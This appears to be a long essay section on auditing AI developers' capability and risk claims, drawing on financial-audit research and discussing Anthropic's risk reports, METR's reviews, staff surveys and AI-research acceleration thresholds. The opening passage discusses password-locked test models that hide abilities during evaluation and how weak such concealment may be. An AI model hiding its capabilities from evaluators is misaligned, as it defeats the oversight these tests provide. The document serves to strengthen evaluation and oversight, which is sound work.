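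Results from even a large trial might not carry over to a new model. Both models that hid abilities in the final game came from the same Llama model, and the tasks had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models' abilities may be easier to elicit than those of models that hold back for reasons of their own. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a few prompts are enough to overcome a test model's concealment, success mainly shows that the concealment was weak.

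Redwood Research points out that researchers can hide only an ability they already know how to elicit, because otherwise they couldn't check whether a method had recovered it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about abilities that no one has yet managed to elicit, which are the ones that could make an inability claim wrong. This problem also applies to ordinary under-elicitation.

An evaluator could also estimate power using older models that people have since tested with much better harnesses. It would rerun its current method on these models with only the tools available at the time, and count how often the method placed a model on the correct side of the threshold. These cases involve natural failures of elicitation instead of planted ones. But the count would probably be too favorable, because it leaves out abilities that people still haven't found.

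Since the power of a method is uncertain, an evaluator should give its answer for a range of power values. If the chance that the model is over the threshold starts at 20%, one clear null result lowers it to 4.8% at 80% power, but only to 13% at 40% power. If a developer would release the model at 5% but not at 13%, the decision depends on the quality of the elicitation, and more attempts in the same harness won't settle it.

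## Look for bias in the developer's judgments

Many inputs to a safety claim are judgments, such as how skilled an attacker to assume or when to stop improving a harness. A developer can defend each judgment on its own and still underestimate the model's capability, because most of the judgments push the estimate down. ISA 540 addresses the same risk in accounting estimates by requiring auditors to consider whether management's judgments point to bias even when each one is reasonable.

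In the invented hacking case, the developer limited its model to 20 million tokens per task, used a harness that handled long tasks badly, and trusted an AI grader that rejected three correct solutions. All three choices lowered the score. Each may have an ordinary explanation, since tokens cost money and every harness and grader has faults. But after finding three errors in the developer's favor and none against it, the evaluator should look harder at the inputs not yet checked.

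### Signs of bias

The table gives an AI counterpart for each of the main signs auditors look for. Each sign may have an innocent explanation, which the evaluator can check.

| Sign in company accounts | Counterpart in an AI evaluation | Possible innocent reason | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided assumptions: each sits at the end of its range that raises profit | The token budget, the attacker's skill and the human baseline all make the model look safer | The developer copied a standard test setup | The result with each assumption at the middle of its range |
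| A changed method: a bank adopts a new formula for defaults in a bad year | A new benchmark, harness or threshold soon after a model did well on the old one | The old test had become too easy | Results under both methods |
| Selective evidence: management challenges only the valuations it dislikes | The developer rechecks only the results that suggest danger | Surprising results deserve a second look | An equally careful recheck of some reassuring results |
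| A figure just inside a limit: profit barely meets its target | An estimate barely below the threshold | Some honest estimates will land there | The calculation, its uncertainty and earlier drafts |
| A pattern over time: losses keep exceeding the allowance | Later tests keep exceeding the developer's upper bounds | Elicitation improved faster than anyone expected | Past estimates next to later results |

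These signs should lead the evaluator to test more, but they are not errors in themselves and don't show that anyone meant to mislead. Under ISA 540, bias intended to mislead is fraud, a far more serious finding that needs its own evidence. An evaluator can usually leave intent aside. For example, a token budget that is too small lowers the score by the same amount whether the developer chose it to get a low score or to save money.

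Some of these signs will appear by chance. If one estimate in ten lands just below its threshold by luck, an honest developer that publishes 20 estimates will have about two that look suspicious, but is very unlikely to have eight.

The PCAOB also tells auditors to check whether a company's estimates have moved from the cautious end of their ranges one year to the optimistic end the next. Each estimate may be defensible, but the change could account for the whole rise in profit. An AI developer could do something similar by assuming a strong attacker while its models are far below a threshold and a weaker attacker once they get close. Evaluators who see only the latest assumptions can't notice this, so they should ask for the previous set too.

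### A survey of 16 staff

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic looked mainly at AI research, which it understands best, and treated a model's ability there as an early sign of its ability in other fields. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

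The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to tick the same box as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 respondents had privately put it at 45%, Anthropic could have reported that every respondent thought the model was below the threshold, even though they all gave it a nearly even chance of crossing it. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

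The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic put "ASL 4," a level in its safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards, in the survey's title and explained at the top that the answers would help to rule this level in or out. METR did not object to Anthropic stating the purpose, but thought it could make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that would rule the level out. The crucial question was also in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months," so respondents saw what Anthropic expected before they answered.

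Five of the 16 initially gave an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic then messaged those five to clarify what they meant, and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be right, and an answer to a misread question is weak evidence. But the other 11 could have misread the question too. If two of them imagined a much harder threshold than Anthropic intended, and would have answered "likely" had they understood it, following up only on the worrying answers would not reveal this.

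METR also thought staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different," and reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But 15 people had put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one had not answered. In its original review, METR called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped the point from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. It also expected Anthropic to restore the word "modest," which was in the survey question but not in the report. Without that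 word, the survey seemed to rule out more than it had.

The answer scale, the wording, the follow-up, the missing answer and the missing word could all make the model look less capable than the respondents thought it was. An auditor would look into that pattern, but it is weak evidence of intent, because Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers in the model's system card, gave METR the survey questions and told METR about the person who hadn't answered.

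Staff surveys can also err in the other direction. METR doubts that people can judge how much AI affects their work, partly because of its own randomized trial with experienced software developers. In early 2025, using AI made the developers' tasks take 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they believed it had made them faster (METR, 2026). METR thinks AI probably helps developers more now, but its newer data is very weak evidence of how much. One reason is that METR cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part.

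Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. If an AI system did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analyzed the results while people chose the overall direction, it would not have fully automated AI research. But METR points out that such a system could still speed up progress enormously and create the same risks.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied substantially on outside evidence, including its own evaluations and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated an important scientific field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic originally presented.

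An evaluator in this position should report both that the conclusion is right and that the developer's evidence doesn't establish it. The developer may use the same method for its next model, and the same conclusion may be wrong for that model.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI." *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

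Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the company's policy changes. A changed threshold is one of the signs in the table, so an evaluator should compare the old and new versions. The new threshold covers acceleration without full automation, which METR had criticized Anthropic for leaving out of its February argument. A model would probably cross this threshold before it could fully automate AI research, so the change does not look like an attempt to make the February claim easier to support.

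In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated an implied speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

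The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out that the estimate was barely within the threshold. A reader could reasonably have assumed it was 1.3 or 1.5. The reassuring wording was in the version that most people could read. An evaluator should always compare public and private versions for differences like this.

Anthropic chose its wording partly because it believed its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The difference became known because Anthropic stated its doubts in the private version and let METR read them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, later wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

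The company also had mixed incentives. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to go public while its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down. Rapid progress might attract investors, but it could also bring Anthropic closer to its own threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing for the listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That warning is stronger than the one in August, though progress in the meantime may explain the difference.

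METR assessed the August claim in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### One assumption behind the factor of two

The threshold is about overall progress, but much of the available evidence is about how fast people work. To apply that evidence to the threshold, a developer has to assume how much faster researchers must work for progress to double.

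When Anthropic assessed an earlier Mythos model, it estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* challenges this estimate. If staff were four times as productive, then by Anthropic's estimate they would have to become about 40 times as productive to double progress. Redwood thinks progress would much more than double if researchers worked 40 times as fast.

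Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, arrives at a much lower figure. Computing power for training also drives progress, so if its growth doesn't speed up, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. She uses a range of two to three times as fast. She then assumes that researchers' labor and computing power for experiments are about equally important, so that algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labor. Labor would then have to rise to four to nine times its current level. Since new ideas get harder to find as progress continues, she suggests that the gain now needed may be about tenfold.

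In October, Anthropic staff answering informal Slack polls said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. That would meet the threshold on Cotra's assumptions, but would fall far short if the required gain were 40 times. METR considered the polls very loose evidence, so they can't show who is right. But the assumption used to convert productivity into progress can determine whether a developer meets the threshold, so an evaluator should ask what the developer assumed and redo the calculation with a different assumption.

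Kwa (2026) instead started from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was of similar quality and no wordier, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree with him. Even if he is right, overall progress may not have doubled, because it also depends on things other than researchers' work.

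### METR's own estimate

METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its own estimate in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Brinsa adds that most, but not all, of METR's team reached this conclusion.

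The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval allows for error in each model's score, but not for METR's choices about how to analyze the scores. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because the earlier figures for Anthropic were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

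METR's headline was therefore also a choice from a wide range, based partly on internal evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published version. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers should not treat it as proof.

METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic's August statement was false. METR was describing October, but the August report covered models only up to July. METR also used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, while Anthropic's policy calls for the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate were 20% higher than METR's baseline, for example, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

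The claim also depends on how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR guessed that AI's share was about 80% by October, and that other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. If progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic could then truthfully have said that AI had not doubled its pace, even though overall progress had reached the threshold. This is only one way to divide the credit, but it shows why an evaluator should check whether the developer's statement and the threshold refer to the same quantity.

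### When the uncertainty is larger than the margin

In *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates*, Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012) examined a similar problem in company accounts. They found estimates at public companies whose uncertainty was many times greater than materiality, the size of error that could change an investor's decision. They questioned whether auditors can give the usual level of assurance on such estimates.

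Suppose a bank values an asset at $500 million, any figure from $450 million to $550 million is defensible, and an error of $5 million would be material. An auditor can confirm that the bank's figure is within that range but, however carefully they work, cannot confirm from the same evidence that it is right to within $5 million.

Anthropic's indicator of 1.97 was 0.03 below the threshold. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is about 57 times as wide as that margin. The range describes October rather than July, but even a tenth of that uncertainty in July would have been several times the margin.

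A rough calculation puts the chance that the true figure is below 2 at only about 52%. This assumes that 1.3 and 3 are the ends of a 90% interval, and that the estimate is as likely to be too high by any given factor as too low by the same factor. The middle of the range is then √(1.3 × 3), or about 1.97, which happens to match Anthropic's indicator. METR did not give its range as a formal interval, but assuming a higher or lower confidence level barely changes the result because the middle is so close to 2.

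With the same relative uncertainty, Anthropic would have needed a central estimate of about 1.3 to be 95% sure that the true value was below 2. Its belief that the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low would raise the 52% somewhat, but raising it to 95% would take very strong evidence.

An evaluator therefore can't confirm whether a figure is above or below a threshold when its reasonable range includes the threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. This is a defensible reading of the central estimates, but the range is too wide to establish it.

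Treating a plausible crossing as a reason to act suits an early-warning threshold, because waiting for conclusive evidence could use up the time the warning was supposed to provide. A developer could object that capability estimates are nearly always uncertain, so it would have to act on almost any threshold if a wide range that reached the threshold were enough. That would be expensive, and some of the precautions would be unnecessary. But having to act on a plausible crossing gives the developer an incentive to get better evidence. If evaluators accepted "not yet" whenever the central estimate was slightly below the threshold, a developer could benefit from measuring badly.

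### Compare past estimates with later events

The third audit approach in AS 2501 uses later events, which can help settle a question that the evidence left open at the time. METR used this approach in its review of Anthropic's February report, where it cited Opus 4.6's months of public use. METR (2026) also used it to review Anthropic's separate claim that the same model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed with the claim, and was more confident because several weeks of public use had brought no major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability.

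In a retrospective review, auditors compare past estimates with what happened to judge how reliable management's estimates are. Under ISA 540, the review is not meant to fault judgments that were reasonable given the information available at the time. But if a bank set aside $8 million, $9 million and $10 million for loan losses in successive years and lost $11 million, $12 million and $13 million, its auditor should test this year's assumed default rate more closely, even if each allowance looked reasonable at the time.

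An evaluator has to adapt the method. If a bank's estimates are unbiased, its losses should sometimes be higher than expected and sometimes lower. But a model's best known score can only rise as people try new harnesses, so almost every developer's first score will eventually look too low. It is fairer to check how often later scores exceeded the upper bounds the developer gave at the time.

Suppose a developer gave upper bounds for eight models, with 90% confidence in each. On average, later scores should exceed about one of the eight. If they exceeded four, the chance of four or more misses by luck would be about 0.5%, provided the errors were independent. If all eight tests used the same faulty harness, the errors would not be independent and the four misses might have a single cause, but the evaluator would still have found that the developer's upper bounds were unreliable. This check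 requires upper bounds, so an evaluator should ask the developer for them before each release.

Revised risk ratings are also useful evidence. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," citing recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the risk report that Axios covered, notes that Anthropic retroactively changed its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content.

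Both changes suggest that earlier ratings may have been too reassuring. The classifier gap already existed when Anthropic made its earlier assessment, so it is direct evidence that the assessment missed something. The cybersecurity incidents, however, might reflect newer models or new uses, which the earlier rating did not cover. An evaluator should ask when each problem began and whether the developer could have found it then. For the misalignment rating, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its review therefore could not reveal much about problems that Anthropic had not recorded.

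Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration have also risen with each revision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces them from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model, and then to METR's 1.9. He attributes the last increase to the addition of newer internal models. New data and real acceleration may explain the upward revisions, though such a pattern can also be a sign of bias. People outside the company guessed low too. Mowshowitz says that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. An error shared by the developer and independent forecasters is more likely to come from the difficulty of the problem than from a wish for a convenient answer.

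### Why hindsight cannot be the main safeguard

A bank can learn from loan losses and increase its allowance because it has many loans, some fail every year, and it usually survives the failures. A developer can't learn this way whether its model enables a catastrophe, because the first clear observation might be the catastrophe.

A period without disasters is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk is constant and independent from month to month, three months without a disaster are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a monthly risk as high as 63%. Other evidence would lead anyone to reject a figure that high, but those three months alone can't rule it out.

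Public use is better evidence about some capabilities than others. If Opus 4.6 could automate a scientific field, many researchers would have an incentive to try it and tell people, so METR could reasonably treat the lack of such reports as some evidence that it can't. But someone using a model to develop a weapon would try to hide it, and the developer might not notice, as the eleven-month classifier gap suggests. A lack of incidents may also mean that safeguards worked rather than that the model was incapable.

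The evidence also arrives after the release decision. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, it did not have the evidence from months of public use that later reassured METR. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can at least add restrictions in response to what it learns later.

Some models never have a public record. Anthropic said in August that it did not plan to release an internal model called "Model 2," which, according to Axios, appeared to be more powerful than its top Mythos model. An unreleased model can still help to build its successor, which is the activity that the threshold for automated research is meant to catch. An evaluator of such a model would need to get the developer's internal incident records and usage data while the developer could still restrict the model's use.

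## Guard against accepting the developer's number

Even an evaluator who knows the signs of bias can give the developer's figure too much weight. Financial auditors have the same problem with company estimates. Researchers have studied it for decades, through interviews and through experiments in which auditors judge accounts that contain a planted error. The participants were financial auditors, so the results are only a guide to what works in AI.

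Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors about how they check fair values and other complex estimates. The auditors overwhelmingly tested the details of management's own estimate instead of using the other approaches the standards allow. They verified its parts one by one and did not critically analyze the estimate as a whole, so they sometimes missed conflicts with other information. For example, a bank might assume few loan defaults because it expects the economy to grow, while budgeting for a recession in the same year. An auditor who checks the estimate and the budget only against their own sources could approve both.

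A dependency register can encourage the same habit. In the hypothetical hacking case, an evaluator who checked each row separately would have accepted the claim, because no single fault was large enough to overturn it.

### Why the habit persists

Griffith and her co-authors blame institutions more than individuals. Auditing standards and firms' policies emphasize verifying management's model. Firms also divide the necessary knowledge between auditors and valuation specialists, which makes it hard for anyone to judge the whole estimate. Checking piece by piece works well for accounts with little uncertainty, such as cash, and firms extended it to estimates, where it probably works less well. Regulators' inspection methods reinforce the habit, and firms are reluctant to change without a clearly better method. If these conventions thwart auditors who are trying in good faith to be skeptical,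 as Griffith and colleagues conclude, telling auditors to try harder won't help much.

AI evaluation has few conventions yet, but it could develop similar ones. For instance, if clients and readers came to see a baseline in OpenAI's Codex as a sign of a competent evaluation, evaluators could satisfy them without questioning the developer's method.

Audit regulators continued to find problems with how auditors test estimates after the interviews. The PCAOB's *Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025), the issue of *Audit Focus* mentioned earlier, reports that some auditors tested significant assumptions only by tracing them to company or outside data, which is close to the piecemeal checking that the interviews described ten years before. It also warns that auditors may anchor on management's estimate, starting from it and adjusting too little, and may give too much weight to evidence that confirms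 it. The guidance covers firms that audit smaller companies and doesn't say how often each failing occurs, so it can't show whether auditors have improved.

Some of those firms now have a second partner review the work on estimates even when the first team saw no significant risk. An AI evaluator could do the same with little effort by asking a colleague from another project to read the draft conclusion and the evidence for it.

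### What happens when auditors see the figure first

Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, tested anchoring on 59 senior auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. They gave the auditors three years of accounts from a company that had overstated its latest gross profit by $1 million because management had not updated its costs, and asked them to estimate what that profit should be. Thirty-one auditors could see the company's own figure of $20.0 million while estimating, and the other 28 saw it only afterward.

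The auditors then received five possible explanations for the rise in profit, three errors and two innocent causes, with the results of an audit test for each. Only 13% of those who had seen the figure first picked the right explanation, compared with 54% of the others. The difference of 41 percentage points is large, but with so few auditors the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19 to 63 points.

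The auditors who had not seen the figure did better even though their estimates were no more accurate. They averaged $18.1 million, about $0.9 million below the correct profit of $19.0 million, while the other group averaged $19.7 million, about $0.7 million too high. But an auditor who expects $18.1 million would be surprised by $20.0 million, and one who expects $19.7 million would not. The auditors who had seen the figure rated the innocent explanations much more likely than the errors (6.6 against 4.7 on a ten-point scale). The others rated them about equally likely (5.8 against 5.2) and so took the possibility of an error more seriously.

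An evaluator's first guess can therefore be useful even if it is wrong. In the invented hacking case, suppose the evaluator had looked at the developer's three previous models and predicted that the new one would solve 45 to 55 tasks. The reported 38 would have been surprisingly low, which would have been a reason to look closely at the harness and the grader. If the evaluator had seen the 38 first, it might have predicted 35 to 45 and noticed nothing odd.

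A developer can also influence an evaluator through the alternative estimates it presents. Hunter's *Outside Auditors and the Inside Truth* describes an experiment by Wolfe, Fitzgerald and Newton in which practicing auditors estimated the cost of a fire at a fictional company. All knew the full range of possible costs. Some saw alternative estimates that management had grouped near its preferred figure, while others saw estimates spread across the range. Those who saw the grouped estimates were more than twice as likely to approve management's figure.

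An AI developer could do the same by trying three similar prompts, getting scores of 37, 38 and 40, and presenting them as evidence that the result is robust. Those scores would not measure performance with a different harness, which in the invented case solved 47 tasks with the same budget. Newton advises auditors to ask for the information behind management's estimates and create their own scenarios. An evaluator should similarly choose its own variations.

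The categories on a rating scale affect judgments too. In another experiment by the same team, 37% of auditors rated a company as low risk when the only options were low and high, but 13% did when the team added a "moderate" option. When an evaluator is asked whether it agrees that a risk is "low", it should therefore write down a probability or a range before it looks at the developer's rating scale.

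Agreement with the developer can also make a weak test look stronger. According to *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* (2004), auditors gave a weak test more credit when its result matched the client's number. An AI evaluator might make the same mistake after quickly rerunning 20 tasks. The evaluator might treat a matching result as confirmation, but would probably look for faults in the rerun if the result were much higher than the developer's. To avoid this double standard, the evaluator can write down the test's estimated detection power before running it.

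### Make contrary evidence harder to dismiss

Psychologists distinguish a deliberative mindset, in which people weigh whether to do something, from an implemental one, in which they have decided and focus on getting it done. An auditor with a long checklist and a deadline is likely to be in the second. In *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015) prompted some auditors to adopt a deliberative mindset before they examined an estimate. Emory Business reports that a simple prompt was enough. Those auditors were better at recognizing that the estimate was unreasonable, because they noticed and used contradictory information from different parts of the audit. Further analysis suggested that they were thinking differently, not just working harder.

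Later results are more mixed. *A study of auditors' professional skepticism* tried several mindsets on a fair-value case and found some support for the deliberative one. Participants in that mindset more often answered correctly about information the case mentioned only in passing. In *An investigation of the relationship between mindsets and tasks*, a deliberative mindset helped participants reach skeptical judgments, but an implemental one helped them act on those judgments. An evaluation team may therefore need both. It could weigh the evidence with no conclusion in mind, but decide beforehand what it will do if it has doubts, for example by agreeing to request another week of access if any score is above 44.

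Changing what people write down may be easier than changing their mindset. In *Improving Auditors' Consideration of Evidence Contradicting Management's Estimate Assumptions*, Austin, Hammersley and Ricci (2019) asked some auditors to document the evidence that supported their preliminary conclusion and others to document the evidence on both sides. The second group was less dismissive of evidence against management's estimate and made better judgments about a biased estimate. The instruction affected both how these auditors interpreted the contrary evidence and how much of it they recorded.

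An AI evaluator could keep the same kind of notes. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, one side would list the very long time horizon when cheating counted as success, and the other would list OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend. The evaluator would explain next to each item why it deserved more or less weight, so a reviewer could see whether the evaluator had applied the same standard to both sides.

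A stronger measure is to assign one member of the team to argue that the model is over the threshold. In the invented case, that person would have a reason to combine the better harness, the corrected marking and the lowest plausible human baseline, and the claim fails when all three are combined. The experiments above don't test this measure directly. It could also become a formality, because colleagues may discount arguments that they know someone was told to make. If a member of the team already has real doubts, the team should probably choose that person.

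### Listen to the specialists

Audit teams often need valuation specialists to check complex estimates. For her 2014 dissertation, *The Role of Valuation Specialists in Auditing Complex Estimates*, Griffith interviewed 28 auditors who had worked extensively with these specialists. The specialists did many of the hardest and most important parts of the work, but the auditors drew the final conclusions, even though they could not fully understand or review the specialists' work. She also found that auditors tended to make that work conform to the team's prevailing view.

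Griffith then ran an experiment on the caveats that specialists sometimes attach to an otherwise clean result. A caveat helped auditors judge a biased estimate when they considered the client less credible, but when they considered the client more credible, they discounted the caveat and judged the same estimate more reasonable. In the Wisconsin School of Business' *Auditors* (2017), she writes that auditors in her experiments seemed to make full use of specialists' comments only when there was already a warning sign. This defeats much of the purpose, since firms hire specialists to notice what auditors would miss.

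Griffith gives the audit of the mortgage company New Century as an extreme example. She writes that specialists at its auditor, KPMG, documented information that contradicted the company's optimistic accounts, but the audit partner ignored their warning. New Century later restated the accounts.

In AI evaluation, the specialist might be a virologist, a security researcher or an engineer who builds harnesses. Suppose the engineer reports that a model solved 47 tasks but kept losing its notes during long runs. A project leader who trusts the developer could easily put the lost notes in an appendix, though they are a good reason to think that 47 is too low. Griffith's results suggest that this danger is greatest when the developer is open and cooperative, because evaluators then have less reason to be wary.

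The engineer could therefore have the right to approve any sentence in the conclusion that relies on their work, and to publish a short dissent if the project leader overrules them. This remedy is an inference from the research on auditors.

Auditors also make the opposite mistake. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) note that auditors often fail to test the data and assumptions behind specialists' estimates. The auditors in the 2015 interviews likewise left specialists to identify and challenge the critical assumptions. Having a say in the conclusion shouldn't exempt a specialist from review. If the engineer says that a better harness would add no more than three tasks, someone should ask what that estimate is based on.

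### Reward doubts that prove wrong

An auditor who investigates a suspicious figure spends time and may annoy the client. If the figure has an innocent explanation, the work can look like a waste, even if the suspicion was reasonable.

In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (Brazel, Jackson and colleagues, 2016), supervisors evaluated a staff member who had investigated an issue. The staff member's judgments and actions were the same in every version, but the investigation found a misstatement in only some. Supervisors gave lower ratings when it found no misstatement, even though the skepticism was appropriate. Staff who consulted their supervisors along the way got better ratings, but they were still rated lower when they found nothing. Auditors in the field told the researchers they expected to be judged this way, which gives them a reason not to investigate.

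The effect seems hard to remove. *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, by Schaefer and Brazel, reports that supervisors penalized fruitless investigations even when the supervisors had approved them. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) reproduced the original result and tried to reduce the effect, but failed.

Rewarding people just once for reasonable doubts that lead nowhere may backfire. In the working paper *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer gave 112 senior auditors a case in which the auditors had already done some appropriate but fruitless checking. Half received a good evaluation for that checking and half a middling one. All then examined a company whose sales had grown while other measures, such as its number of customers, had fallen.

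The reward made auditors less skeptical on this second task by appealing to their self-interest. They saw the good evaluation as lucky and unlikely to happen again, an attitude the researchers compare to quitting while you're ahead. Rewarded auditors recognized that the more severe warning signs contradicted the company's account, but they did not become more likely to act on them and were less willing to tell their manager about them.

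Auditors whose own supervisors had rewarded such work in the past were more motivated to be skeptical. Shipman (2021) reports that in the published version of the research, consistent support led auditors to identify and investigate more warning signs. The researchers also surveyed 127 supervisors. Supervisors evaluated a subordinate's reasonable but fruitless skepticism more favorably if they expected their own superiors to reward them for it, or if they had worked in places where junior and senior staff consulted each other.

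An evaluation organization could apply this by judging the decision to investigate before anyone knows the result. Suppose a staff member asks to spend two of the team's ten days checking an AI grader by hand. The manager would record whether this is a good use of time given what the team knows, and would use that rating in the annual review even if the grader turned out to be fine. According to the working paper, firms usually train auditors in skepticism with cases that contain a misstatement. Evaluators could train on some cases in which the suspicion was reasonable and the developer was right.

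### Working rules

The table combines the rules with the evidence for each. "Experiment" means that researchers tested something close to the rule on auditors.

| Rule | In practice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Record an expectation first | Write down a range and the reasons for it before opening the developer's results. If the project leader already knows the score, ask a colleague who doesn't. | Experiment by Pike and colleagues. Using a colleague is an inference. |
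| Choose the alternatives yourself | Vary the harness, budget and baseline, not just the inputs the developer varied. | Experiment that Hunter describes. It showed the problem and did not test the remedy. |
| Seek contrary evidence | Keep notes on both sides from the first day. | Experiments by Austin and colleagues on notes and by Griffith and colleagues on mindset. |
| Assign someone to argue that the model is over the threshold | Give that person the transcripts and the right to request a rerun. | Inference. |
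| Give specialists a say in the conclusion | Let them approve the sentences that rely on their work or publish a disagreement. | Inference. Griffith documented the problem but did not test this remedy. |
| Reward well-founded doubts that prove wrong | Rate the decision to investigate before the result is in, and do so every time. | Partial. Consistent support helped in the research on rewards, but a single reward backfired. Rating the decision early is an inference. |

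An evaluator with little time should start with the expectation and the notes, which take almost no effort and have experimental support. Rewards take much longer to work because staff won't believe the policy is real until they have seen several fruitless investigations treated well.

### How much doubt is useful

Auditing researchers disagree about how suspicious an auditor should be at the start. On the neutral view, the auditor assumes management is neither honest nor dishonest and judges by the evidence. Under presumptive doubt, the auditor assumes some carelessness, incompetence or dishonesty until the evidence suggests otherwise. Mark Nelson's 2009 review leans toward presumptive doubt, defining skepticism as judgments and decisions that reflect a heightened assessment of the risk that a claim is wrong. Nolder and Kadous (2018), in *Grounding the Professional Skepticism Construct in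 Mindset and Attitude Theory*, note that there is still no consensus on what skepticism is or how to measure it. This makes it hard to show which starting point gives better audits.

For inability claims, it makes sense to doubt the developer's elicitation while staying neutral about its motives. The evidence on token budgets and harnesses gives good reason to expect a first score to be too low, whoever measured it. An evaluator can account for this by assuming that the developer's harness has 40% detection power until the developer shows that it has 80%. Under that assumption, a null result is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability.

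But too much doubt can waste effort and raise false alarms. Financial auditors often face this problem because most accounts contain no serious error. The working paper on rewards cites an analysis of 160 audit samples, of which nearly 60% contained no misstatement. In the paper's own experiment, 26% of the auditors said they had never found a material misstatement. Most warning signs that an auditor follows up will therefore have an innocent explanation.

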